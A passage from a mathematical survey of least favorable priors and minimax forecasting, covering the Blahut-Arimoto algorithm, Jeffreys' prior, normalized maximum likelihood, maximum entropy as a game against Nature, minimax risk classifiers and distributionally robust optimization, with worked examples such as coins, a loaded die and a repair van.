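with redundancy measured in natural-log units, or nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) writes the algorithm in this form.

Nature's step is a softened best response. A full best response would put all the weight on the source with the largest redundancy, which is the constant source in the two-source example with even odds. The forecaster would then give 1 a probability of zero, making the coin's redundancy infinite, and Nature would move all the weight to the coin. Nature instead maximizes average redundancy minus the divergence of the new prior from the old one, as He, Saunderson and Fawzi (2023) describe in *A Bregman Proximal Perspective on Classical and Quantum Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms*. They show that the algorithm is a case of mirror descent,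 the family of methods that Montiel Olea and Zubova used for a bounded normal mean.

The weight on the coin starts at 0.5 and then goes to 0.464, 0.441 and 0.426. At that point the average redundancy is 0.321 bits and the largest is 0.345, so the capacity lies between them. Arimoto proved that the mutual information never falls from one round to the next and that the number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to $1/a$, where $a$ is the allowed error. Every source needs a positive weight at the start, because each round multiplies the weights and a weight of zero would stay zero.

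Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, ran the algorithm on graphics processors for a channel that loses some of the bits sent through it. Their largest inputs had 31 bits, so the prior covered more than two billion states. The "prior" here is how often a sender uses each input, so it need not be interpreted as a belief. *MOSAIC* (2024), a method for detecting AI-written text, treats several language models as the sources. It calculates new capacity-achieving weights for each context in which the models predict the next token.

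### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose the sources are coins, one for each probability of heads $\theta$ from 0 to 1. For a single toss, the least favorable prior gives probability 1/2 to the coin that always lands heads and 1/2 to the coin that always lands tails. The resulting mixture gives heads probability 1/2, and its redundancy is 1 bit for either of these coins. Its redundancy is zero for a fair coin, because knowing that the coin is fair wouldn't improve the prediction.

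For two tosses, the least favorable prior gives probability 15/34 to each of the two extreme coins and 2/17 to a fair coin. The redundancy is $\log_2(17/8)\approx1.09$ bits for these three coins and lower for every other coin. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, found that least favorable priors are almost always discrete when the amount of data is finite. As with a bounded normal mean, this is because an analytic risk function reaches its maximum at only finitely many points unless it is constant. The redundancy can be constant when the problem has an exact symmetry, as with a location on a circle, and then the least favorable prior is uniform.

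Mattingly and colleagues recommend these priors for ordinary Bayesian analysis when little is known in advance. In one of their examples, two radioactive isotopes have unknown decay rates, and noisy measurements are taken at two times. When the noise is large, the prior allows only two points, one where both isotopes decay instantly and one where neither decays. As the noise falls, the prior adds points where the two rates are equal, then points where they differ. The number of points therefore depends on how much the experiment can distinguish, which they present as a way to choose a suitably simple model.

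Such a prior is risky outside the experiment it was built for. After one toss lands heads, a forecaster using the two-point prior is certain that the coin always lands heads. If she then predicted a second toss and it landed tails, her loss would be infinite.

### Jeffreys' prior and its failure at the edges

As the number of tosses $n$ grows, the points become more numerous and closer together. *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (2017) studies this transition. The least favorable prior approaches *Jeffreys' prior*, whose density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information $J(\theta)$. Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of one observation changes with the parameter. For a coin, $J(\theta) = 1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so Jeffreys' prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2).

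A rough calculation explains the square root. After $n$ observations, only parameter values within about $1/\sqrt{nJ(\theta)}$ of the truth still fit the data well. A prior with density $w$ gives that range a probability of about $w(\theta)/\sqrt{nJ(\theta)}$, and the redundancy is roughly minus the logarithm of this probability. For one parameter, the exact large-sample formula is

$$D(P_\theta^n\|P_w^n)\approx\frac12\log\frac{n}{2\pi e}+\log\frac{\sqrt{J(\theta)}}{w(\theta)},$$

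where $P_\theta^n$ and $P_w^n$ are the distributions of the whole sample under the source and the mixture. Taking $w$ proportional to $\sqrt J$ makes the redundancy the same for every $\theta$. Lowering it anywhere would mean raising $w$ there and reducing it somewhere else. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved in 1994 that Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable in this sense for smooth families of distributions.

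For 100 tosses of a coin, the formula gives a total of about 2.9 bits, and ten times as many tosses add only 1.7 bits. Under squared error, the least favorable prior for 100 tosses was Beta(5, 5), which favors nearly fair coins, whereas the one under log loss favors heavily biased coins because a forecaster who knew the bias could use it to predict the tosses better.

The approximation is inaccurate near the edges of the parameter space. If a coin always lands tails, the Jeffreys mixture gives 100 tails a probability of about 0.056, so its redundancy is 4.1 bits, while the approximation gives 2.9. As the sequence grows, the gap tends to $\tfrac12\log_2(2e)\approx1.2$ bits. The formula assumes that the parameter values that fit the data well form a bell curve around the true value, but near $\theta=0$ the boundary cuts the curve off.

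Jeffreys' prior gives coins with $\theta$ below about $1/n$ a total probability of only about $0.64/\sqrt n$, so they barely affect the average redundancy. Its Bayes risk still approaches the capacity, even though its Bayes forecast is not asymptotically minimax. Yagli and colleagues fix the forecast by adding a little prior weight near the edges.

*Nonsubjective Priors via Predictive Relative Entropy Regret* (Sweeting, Datta and Ghosh, 2006) avoids part of the problem by scoring only predictions made after some data have arrived and measuring each prior's performance relative to that of Jeffreys' prior. Under this criterion, Jeffreys' prior is minimax in large samples for regular one-parameter models, but other priors can do better in models with more parameters.

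### Predicting an individual sequence

Some forecasters do not want to assume that any of the sources is true. They can compare their loss on the actual data with that of whichever source fits those data best in hindsight. The difference is again a regret:

$$\log_2\frac{\max_\theta P_\theta(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Yuri Shtarkov found the forecast that minimizes the largest regret over all $x$. It assigns each $x$ the highest probability that any source gives it, divided by the sum $S$ of these maxima. This *normalized maximum likelihood* forecast has regret $\log_2 S$ for every $x$. Any other forecast gives some $x$ a lower probability, and therefore a larger regret, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

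In the example of the constant source and the coin, the maximum probabilities are 1 for symbol 0 and 1/2 for symbol 1. The forecast is therefore 2/3 and 1/3, with a regret of 0.58 bits. Yagli and colleagues also study criteria between average and worst-case regret. Under one of these, the forecast gives 0 a probability of 3/4, between the 4/5 under minimax redundancy and the 2/3 under minimax regret.

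This forecast happens to be a mixture, with weight 2/3 on the coin. In general it need not be, as Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, show with three sources:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Source B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Source C | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| Minimax-regret forecast | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

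Every source gives outcome 2 a probability of at least 3/7, so no mixture of them can match the minimax forecast, which gives it 1/3. Writing that forecast as a weighted sum of the sources requires weights of −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. The best mixture with nonnegative weights is source C alone, and its largest regret is 0.81 bits, compared with 0.58 bits for the minimax forecast.

A least favorable distribution still exists, but it is over outcomes instead of sources. If Nature draws the data from a distribution $R$, the forecaster's best reply is $Q=R$, and the average regret is $\log_2 S$ minus the divergence of $R$ from the normalized maximum likelihood. Nature's best choice is therefore the normalized maximum likelihood. In the example, this gives each outcome probability 1/3. The forecaster's rule is Bayes-optimal against this distribution, even though no prior over the three sources can generate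 it.

Negative weights are a mathematical convenience, and the forecast probabilities are never negative. Barron and colleagues use these weights to speed up computation, because predicting a sequence step by step with normalized maximum likelihood otherwise requires sums over an enormous number of terms.

Mixtures can also fall short in large samples. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, show that variants of Jeffreys' prior come arbitrarily close to the minimax regret in exponential families, which include coins and normal distributions. In other smooth families, generally no prior restricted to the family does so. Some sequences carry more or less information about the parameter than a typical sample from any source would, so the forecaster needs to put some weight on distributions outside the family. Because such sequences are rare, averaging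 over random data hides the problem.

### When only later predictions count

Users of a language model care about the predictions it makes after training, so Bondaschi and Gastpar score the forecaster only on a final batch of data, after it has trained on $n$ earlier batches from the same source. In their version of the theorem, the minimax redundancy is the largest mutual information between the source and the final batch, *given* the training data. The minimax forecast averages the sources using the least favorable prior updated on the training data.

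The least favorable prior changes because Nature gains nothing from uncertainty that training will remove. For the constant source and the coin:

| Symbols scored | Prior weight on the coin | Minimax redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 0.40 | 0.32 bits |
| Both | 0.43 | 0.56 bits |
| The second, after seeing the first | 0.47 | 0.24 bits |

A 1 in training proves that the source is the coin, so the coin is now easier to identify. Nature has to give it more prior weight to keep the forecaster unsure after she sees a 0.

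For a coin of unknown bias, Bondaschi and Gastpar prove that the minimax redundancy of the final batch is at least about $\tfrac12\log(1+1/n)$ when the batches are long. This is the difference between the extra log loss from not knowing the bias over $n+1$ batches and over $n$. Forecasts that add a constant between 1/2 and 1 to the counts of heads and tails come close to this bound, as long as the bias is not near 0 or 1.

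The edges matter even when the final batch is a single symbol. According to Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, the smallest worst-case redundancy with $m$ symbols and $N$ observations is about $(m-1)/(2N)$ nats. Adding the same constant to every count gives at best $0.509(m-1)/N$. Adding 3/4 reaches the optimum if the forecaster adjusts the rule for very rare symbols. Nobody had a closed formula for the least favorable prior when the paper was written.

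Fogel and Feder then drop the assumption that the data come from a source. They leave out each symbol of a fixed sequence in turn, predict it from the rest, and compare the average loss with that of the best single distribution in hindsight. The minimax regret is about $(m-1)/N$, twice the regret for random data. The optimal forecast must have the same regret on every sequence.

### Bounds without the least favorable prior

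In complicated models, the theorem is useful even if no one can find the least favorable prior, because any allowed prior gives a lower bound on the minimax redundancy and any forecast gives an upper bound. Aggarwal (2026) applies both bounds in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* to a yes-or-no event whose probability depends on all past inputs. Each input is a random $+1$ or $-1$. The log-odds of the event are a weighted sum of the inputs, where the input from $j$ steps ago has an unknown weight between $-r_j$ and $r_j$, and the limits $r_j$ add up to at most $B$.

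Over $T$ rounds, the input from $j$ steps ago affects $T-j+1$ predictions. Aggarwal proves that the minimax redundancy lies between $c\,\Gamma/\max\{1,B^2\}$ and $\Gamma/2$, in nats, where $c\approx0.0074$ and

$$\Gamma=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log\big(1+(T-j+1)\,r_j^2\big).$$

For a weight that affects 10,000 predictions, the upper bound adds 2.3 nats of loss if the weight's limit is 0.1, but only 0.005 if its limit is 0.001. Earlier bounds added about the same amount for every weight the forecaster tried to learn, even those too small to matter. Aggarwal's lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of nearly 70 even when $B$ is at most 1, so they mainly establish how the extra loss grows. The factor 1/2 is asymptotically exact when most of the extra loss comes from weights that the data can estimate precisely.

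The upper bound comes from a Bayes mixture that gives each weight an independent normal prior with standard deviation $r_j$. This prior puts probability on weights beyond their known limits, so it cannot be the least favorable prior. Aggarwal chose it because the resulting redundancy is easy to bound.

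## Maximum entropy distributions as least favorable, from 1979

Suppose a forecaster knows that a loaded die averages 4.5 per roll (a fair die averages 3.5) and knows nothing else about it. Many distributions over the six faces have this mean. The *maximum entropy principle*, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes began to promote in the mid-1950s, tells her to use the one with the largest Shannon entropy,

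$$H(P)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For this die, entropy is largest when faces 1 to 6 have probabilities of about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. Supporters of the principle say this distribution assumes the least beyond the known mean. But high entropy doesn't make a distribution more likely to be the true one. Grünwald and Dawid also note that the arguments for the principle have often been unclear or disputed.

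In *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, Topsøe (1979) gave a different rationale for maximum entropy. In Topsøe's game, an observer picks a code for storing outcomes, and Nature picks any distribution consistent with what the observer knows. The observer's loss is the average code length, which amounts to log loss, so choosing a code is equivalent to choosing a forecast. Topsøe proved that if the allowed distributions form a convex set and their entropies are bounded, the smallest worst-case loss equals the least upper bound of those entropies, and exactly one code achieves it. If some allowed distribution has the largest entropy, that distribution is least favorable and is also the observer's best forecast.

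The worst case here is the whole loss, not the redundancy, so Nature also gains from randomness that no forecaster could remove.

The observer can have a best forecast even when Nature has no best distribution. If the die's mean must be above 4.5, the entropy of the allowed distributions can get arbitrarily close to its upper limit but never reach it. The best forecast is still the one for a mean of exactly 4.5. Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) argued that the equilibrium of this game is a more basic principle than maximizing entropy.

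### The proof for a known mean

Let $t(x)$ be a quantity whose mean $\tau$ the forecaster knows. For the die, $t(x)=x$ and $\tau=4.5$. Under mild conditions, some allowed distribution $P^*$ has probabilities of the form

$$p^*(x)=2^{\,\alpha_0+\alpha t(x)}.$$

Distributions of this form make up an *exponential family*. For the die, each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower face.

If the forecaster announces $p^*$, her loss on outcome $x$ is $-\alpha_0-\alpha t(x)$. This is linear in $t(x)$, so her expected loss depends only on the mean of $t(X)$, which is the same for every allowed $P$:

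$$\mathbb E_P[-\log_2 p^*(X)]=-\alpha_0-\alpha\tau=H(P^*).$$

Her loss is 4.20 bits on a roll of 1 and falls by about 0.54 bits with each higher face. The forecast is an equalizer rule, so her average loss is 2.33 bits per roll both for a die that shows only 4s and 5s, equally often, and for one that shows 1 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.7.

Next, $P^*$ has the largest entropy of any allowed distribution. The entropy of an allowed $P$ is the smallest expected log loss that a forecast can have against $P$, so it is at most the expected log loss of $p^*$ against $P$, which is $H(P^*)$.

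Finally, $p^*$ is minimax. Any other forecast $Q$ has expected loss $H(P^*)+D(P^*\|Q)$ against $P^*$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The worst-case loss of $Q$ is at least this large, so it exceeds $H(P^*)$.

The forecaster could have announced any distribution, including one whose mean isn't 4.5. Grünwald and Dawid stress that her best forecast satisfies the constraint as a consequence of the argument, not because anyone required it.

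With continuous data, a forecast can be Bayes against the least favorable distribution without being minimax. If she knows only that the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, the maximum entropy distribution is the standard normal. Suppose she announces the normal density but halves it at exactly −1 and 1. This doesn't change her expected loss under the normal distribution, because those two points have probability zero. But a fair coin toss between −1 and 1 also has mean 0 and variance 1, and under it her loss is one bit higher than if she had left the density alone, so her altered forecast isn't minimax.

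### Every loss has its own entropy

Grünwald and Dawid extended the argument from log loss to other losses. They took the *generalized entropy* of a distribution to be its Bayes risk, the smallest expected loss any action can attain against it. The allowed distribution with the largest generalized entropy is therefore least favorable, and if the game has a saddle point, some Bayes rule against it is minimax.

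For log loss, the generalized entropy is Shannon entropy. Under *Brier loss*, a forecaster announces probabilities $q$ and loses the sum of squared differences between $q$ and the outcome, coded as 1 for the face that came up and 0 for the others. The entropy is then $1-\sum_x p(x)^2$. Under *zero-one loss*, she names a face and loses 1 if she is wrong, so the entropy is 1 minus the probability of the most likely face.

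The proof for a known mean also carries over. If a rule is Bayes against some allowed distribution and its loss is a linear function of $t(x)$, the rule has the same expected loss against every allowed distribution, and the two form a saddle point. Under log loss, linearity makes the probabilities exponential in $x$. Brier loss is linear in the announced probability of the outcome, so the probabilities themselves must be linear:

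$$p(x)=\frac16+\frac{x-3.5}{17.5}.$$

For the same die and the same known mean, the least favorable distribution differs with each loss:

| Loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Brier | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Zero-one | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared error | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

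In the last row, the forecaster guesses a number and the loss is its squared distance from the roll, so the least favorable distribution is again the one with the largest variance.

Using the wrong row raises her worst-case expected loss. If she announces the Brier probabilities but is scored by log loss, her worst case rises from 2.33 to 2.80 bits. This happens with a die that shows only 1s and 6s, because she gave 1 so little probability. If she announces the log-loss probabilities but is scored by Brier loss, her worst case rises from 0.78 to 0.82, with a die that shows only 4s and 5s.

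The forecasts for the two losses differ more when the mean is more extreme. Log loss is infinite if an outcome occurs that the forecaster gave probability 0, so she must put some probability on every face that could come up. For a mean of 5, the log loss forecast gives face 1 a probability of 0.02. The Brier forecast gives faces 1 to 6 probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The Brier forecast is no longer an equalizer rule, since a die that sometimes shows 1 gives her a lower expected loss than the worst case.

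A forecaster who knows only the mean therefore cannot determine a distribution until she also specifies what she will use it for.

### Why zero-one loss can require randomizing

Under zero-one loss, the least favorable distribution minimizes the probability of the most likely face. If no face may have a probability above 1/4, the highest possible mean is 4.5, reached by giving 3, 4, 5 and 6 a probability of 1/4 each. No distribution with a lower cap could reach that mean, so this one is least favorable, and the best guess against it is wrong with probability 3/4.

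Guessing any of those four faces is Bayes-optimal against it, but no fixed guess is minimax. If she always guesses 6, the die may show only 4s and 5s, and she is always wrong. The same is true of every other face, because some die with mean 4.5 never shows it.

She also shouldn't copy Nature's distribution. If she guesses 3, 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability, she is wrong 84% of the time against a die that shows 2 with probability 0.375 and 6 otherwise. One minimax rule is to guess 3, 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Her chance of being right when the roll is $x$ is then at least $0.1x-0.2$. Since the mean roll is 4.5, this chance averages at least 0.25, so her error probability is at most 0.75.

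Grünwald and Dawid warn that maximizing entropy therefore solves only part of the problem, as in matching pennies. Here it narrows the forecaster's choice to four faces, but the forecaster must still work out how to randomize among them.

### The conflict with conditioning

Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether people should maximize entropy. They note that the minimax interpretation will persuade only those who already accept minimax reasoning, which has its own problems. Some problems with maximum entropy also carry over to their generalized version, including a conflict with Bayesian updating that Teddy Seidenfeld and Jos Uffink had discussed. One referee said they had not resolved this problem but had "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

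The conflict appears with just three outcomes, −1, 0 and 1. With no information, maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/3. Suppose the forecaster will soon learn the mean. If it is 0.5, maximum entropy will give the outcome 0 a probability of about 0.27. This probability is below 1/3 for every mean except 0, where it equals 1/3.

If she updated by conditioning, her probability of 0 today would equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after learning the mean. Those probabilities are all at most 1/3, so their average can equal 1/3 only if she is certain that hers will be 1/3. She would then have to be certain that the mean is 0, even though she started with no information about it.

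There is no contradiction if the probabilities are only moves in a game. When the forecaster will see the mean before she forecasts, Nature's best plan is to set the mean to 0 with certainty. Her forecasts for other means are replies to plans that Nature did not choose. The contradiction arises when she treats all these distributions as her beliefs.

Brier loss avoids this conflict if the possible means all lie between −2/3 and 2/3, because its least favorable distribution then always gives 0 a probability of 1/3. The conflict returns if more extreme means are possible.

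Updating and maximum entropy can also give the same distribution. *The concentration game* (2026) describes a posterior in which each option's probability is proportional to its prior probability times an exponential of its score. Among all distributions with the same mean score, this posterior has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, and minimizing that divergence is a form of entropy maximization. But the constraint uses the posterior's own mean score, so the forecaster must learn that number some other way before she can use the constraint in place of updating.

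### From known averages to classifiers

A learning algorithm can use averages in its training data as constraints in place of a known mean. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, did this for predicting a label $Y$ from features $X$. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) uses one distribution, the training data, and restricts the rules that a learner may choose. Farnia and Tse instead allowed every rule and took the worst case over a set of distributions. In each of these distributions, the features are distributed as in the training data, and the average of each feature times the label matches its training average.

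The least favorable distribution is then the allowed one with the largest *conditional* entropy, meaning the smallest average loss attainable by someone who sees the features. If the average of $Y^2$ is also fixed, squared-error loss leads to ordinary least-squares regression. Log loss leads to logistic regression, which Adam Berger and colleagues had already linked to maximum conditional entropy. Farnia and Tse derived the linear and logistic forms from the loss and the averages they chose to match, rather than assuming them. Someone who fits a logistic regression therefore gets the Bayes rule for a least favorable distribution without having to write that distribution down.

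Zero-one loss gave a new classifier, the *maximum entropy machine*. With labels −1 and 1, it computes a score $z=w\cdot x$ from fitted weights $w$. If the score is between −1 and 1, it predicts label 1 with probability $(1+z)/2$. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the same sign as the score. When the score is strictly between −1 and 1, the least favorable distribution makes both labels equally likely, so any prediction is Bayes-optimal. As with the die, the exact prediction probabilities affect the expected loss only under other distributions.

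Allowing randomized rules also makes the fitting easier. Finding the linear rule with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, but the weights of the maximum entropy machine minimize the average of a convex loss,

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1-yz}{2},\ -yz\Big\}.$$

In Farnia and Tse's experiments, the method could outperform the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier that also minimizes a convex substitute for the error rate.

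### Minimax risk classifiers

Fixing the features' distribution at its training value simplifies the fitting but weakens the guarantee. A finite sample almost never has exactly the true distribution of features, so the true distribution is usually outside the set, and the worst-case error need not bound the real one. Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez (2020), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification*, therefore let Nature choose the distribution of the features as well. Their *minimax risk classifiers* require only that certain averages be close to the training averages:

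$$\big|\mathbb E_P[\Phi(X,Y)]-\hat\tau\big|\le\lambda,$$

where $\Phi$ is a list of functions of the features and label, $\hat\tau$ holds their training averages, and $\lambda$ holds the allowed errors. If the true distribution satisfies these inequalities, the largest entropy in the set is an upper bound on the classifier's true risk.

The allowed errors add a penalty $\lambda\cdot|\mu|$ on the classifier's coefficients $\mu$. This is L1 regularization, a common way to set unhelpful coefficients to zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the set more likely to contain the true distribution but also raises the worst-case error, so the learner's error bound is more likely to hold but less informative.

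For zero-one loss, fitting the classifier is a linear program, and its dual is Nature's problem. Nature chooses a probability distribution over pairs of a training input and a set of labels. Given a pair, the true label is equally likely to be any label in the set, so if the set contains $k$ labels, the best guess is wrong with probability $1-1/k$. The classifier's linear program needs one constraint for each pair, or about 61 million constraints for 60,000 images of the ten digits.

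Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, made this practical by starting with a few constraints and adding the ones that the current solution violates most. They find those constraints by sorting the labels by score, which avoids checking every set of labels. In their experiments, the method was up to 10 times faster on large datasets and around 100 times faster when there were many classes.

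Convex programs can find least favorable pairs in testing problems too. In *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, each hypothesis limits certain averages of the data, and a solver searches for the two distributions that are hardest to tell apart.

### How a classifier's probabilities relate to Nature's

With log loss, the minimax forecast is the least favorable distribution itself, so it is tempting to read any robust classifier's output this way. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, show how misleading that can be. They study a family of losses between zero-one loss and log loss. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability $h$, its loss is

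$$\beta\,\big(1-h^{1/\beta}\big),\qquad \beta\ge1.$$

At $\beta=1$ this loss is the error probability of a randomized guess, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches log loss. They prove that for $\beta>1$, the least favorable probability of each label is proportional to $h^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$.

Suppose the minimax classifier gives one of two labels a probability of 0.9. Under log loss, the least favorable distribution also gives that label 0.9. The least favorable probability is 0.88 at $\beta=10$, 0.75 at $\beta=2$, and 0.5 at $\beta=1$. Recovering the distribution that would justify a classifier's output therefore requires knowing which loss the developers used.

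Machine-learning researchers already used these losses because they are less sensitive to wrong labels than log loss. But they turned scores into probabilities with the same formula for every $\beta$, which made the training problem nonconvex in the scores and prone to underfitting. The minimax derivation gives each $\beta$ its own formula and makes the problem convex in the scores. In tests with deep networks, Bondugula and colleagues found that the new method was accurate and converged faster. Its probabilities also matched observed frequencies better than the older method's, especially when some training labels were wrong. The worst-case loss still bounds the classification error if the true distribution lies in the set.

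### Entropy of matrices

The same game works when Nature chooses a matrix instead of a distribution. In *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, Wu and Farnia (2026) study matrices whose eigenvalues are nonnegative and sum to 1, and measure a matrix's entropy by the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues. Physicists use such matrices to describe quantum states, and machine-learning researchers use them to record how similar the items in a dataset are to each other. Wu and Farnia prove that, in a convex and compact set of these matrices with eigenvalues bounded away from zero, the matrix with the largest entropy is Nature's choice at a saddle point under a matrix version of log loss.

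One application is filling in a partly observed similarity matrix, where Wu and Farnia choose the completion with the largest entropy. For two items whose similarity $s$ is unknown, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$, so the entropy is largest at $s=0$. The method therefore treats the items as unrelated.

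## Distributionally robust optimization: when a least favorable distribution exists

Minimax risk classifiers guard against every distribution that roughly matches certain averages of the training data. In *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), the decision maker more often guards against every distribution close to the training data as a whole. She solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\Gamma}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)],$$

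where $\theta$ is her decision (an order quantity, say, or the weights of a model), $Z$ is the outcome and $\Gamma$ is the ambiguity set. If $\Gamma$ contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary ERM.

Operations researchers came to this problem through inventories. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how much stock a shop should order if it knows only the mean and variance of demand. *The Distributionally Robust Cyclic Inventory Routing Problem* (2026) covers deliveries to customers whose demand has a known range, a known mean and a limit on its deviation. It proves that the worst-case distribution needs only a limited number of demand levels, and in one special case only two.

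Later researchers built $\Gamma$ around a sample. A decision that is optimal for the sample can do badly on new data, either because the sample is unrepresentative or because conditions change after training, as Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023) explain in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In machine learning, Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also wanted models that work well for subpopulations nobody has identified. (If the learner knows the groups, she can build the set from them directly.)

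### Changing the weights: divergence balls

Suppose a dispatcher must park a repair van on a long straight road. The last three calls came from kilometers 0, 4 and 10, and her loss is the distance from the van to the next call. If the next call is equally likely to come from any of the three places, she should park at the median, kilometer 4, which gives an average distance of 3.33 km.

A *divergence ball* contains every distribution whose divergence from the training distribution is at most a radius $r$. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, Nature can change how often each past call recurs, but it cannot add calls from new places, because that would make the divergence infinite.

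To find Nature's best reply to a fixed decision, let $p_i$ be the original weights, $\ell_i$ the losses and $q_i$ Nature's new weights. Suppose first that Nature pays a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of divergence. Define

$$q_i^*=\frac{p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{S},\qquad S=\sum_j p_j\,e^{\ell_j/\lambda}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\lambda D(q\|p)=\lambda\log S-\lambda D(q\|q^*).$$

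Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=q^*$. The worst-case weights are therefore the original weights times the exponential of the scaled loss. They are also the worst case in a ball of radius $D(q^*\|p)$. Any weights in the ball with a higher expected loss than $q^*$ would have no larger penalty, so they would also do better in the penalized problem, contradicting the optimality of $q^*$.

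*Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) credits this formula to a 2013 paper by Hu and Hong. In *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), a paper on decision makers for whom information is costly, the same formula gives the worst-case prior near a benchmark prior.

For the van at kilometer 4 and $\lambda=4$, the exponentials are $e^1=2.72$, $e^0=1$ and $e^{1.5}=4.48$. Dividing by their sum gives the worst-case weights:

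| Call from | Distance to van at km 4 | Original weight | Worst-case weight for km 4 | Least favorable weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| km 0 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| km 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| km 10 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The average distance rises from 3.33 to 4.61 km. The radius of this ball is about 0.146 nats.

The worst-case weights for kilometer 4 are not least favorable, because under them the dispatcher could cut the average distance to 4.05 km by parking at kilometer 10. The least favorable weights, in the last column, make every position from kilometer 4 to kilometer 10 equally good, with an average distance of 4.57 km. Only one of those positions, kilometer 4.63, is minimax. The exponential formula gives the same least favorable weights at that position.

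### Moving the data: Wasserstein balls

A *Wasserstein ball*, the kind of set that Xie and colleagues used for hypothesis tests, lets Nature move the data points within a total budget $\varepsilon$. Moving one unit of probability from $\hat z$ to $z$ uses $c(z,\hat z)$ of this budget. The transport cost $c$ is usually a power of the distance, but the decision maker can choose it to reflect what she knows. For example, she can rule out a move by giving it infinite cost.

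Even deciding whether a given distribution lies in the ball can be computationally intractable. Finding the worst-case loss is often much easier because, under mild continuity conditions,

$$\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\,c(z,\hat z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

The right side is a minimization over one number, $\lambda$, which acts as a price for moving probability.

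Let the cost be squared distance and the budget $\varepsilon$ be 1. Moving a call $v$ km farther from the van adds $v$ to the loss and costs $\lambda v^2$. The net gain is largest at $v=1/(2\lambda)$, where it equals $1/(4\lambda)$. With the van at kilometer 4, the right side is $\lambda+3.33+1/(4\lambda)$, which is smallest at $\lambda=1/2$. Every call then moves 1 km farther away, and the worst-case distance is 4.33 km. By the same calculation, the worst case adds 1 km wherever she parks, so kilometer 4 is still the best place.

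The calls from kilometers 0 and 10 move to −1 and 11. The call from kilometer 4 can move to kilometer 3 or 5, and a van parked at kilometer 4 has the same loss either way. If Nature moves all of the call's probability to kilometer 5, the resulting distribution is a worst case for kilometer 4, but a dispatcher who knew it would park at kilometer 5 and average 4 km. To prevent that, Nature must split the probability evenly between kilometers 3 and 5. No parking place then has an average distance below 4.33 km, so this distribution is least favorable.

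### Conditions for an equilibrium

Shafiee and colleagues give conditions under which a transport-based problem has a saddle point, which they call a *Nash equilibrium*. Apart from technical requirements, they are:

- The decisions form a convex set, and the loss is convex in the decision.
- The loss is lower semicontinuous in the decision. For at least one distribution in the ball, the decisions whose expected loss is below any given level form a compact set.
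- The loss is upper semicontinuous in the outcome and grows more slowly with distance than the transport cost does.

The first two conditions make max-min equal min-max and guarantee a minimax decision. The first and third also give this equality and guarantee a least favorable distribution. All three together give a saddle point. The transport cost need not be convex or symmetric. The theorem does not apply to many neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the decision.

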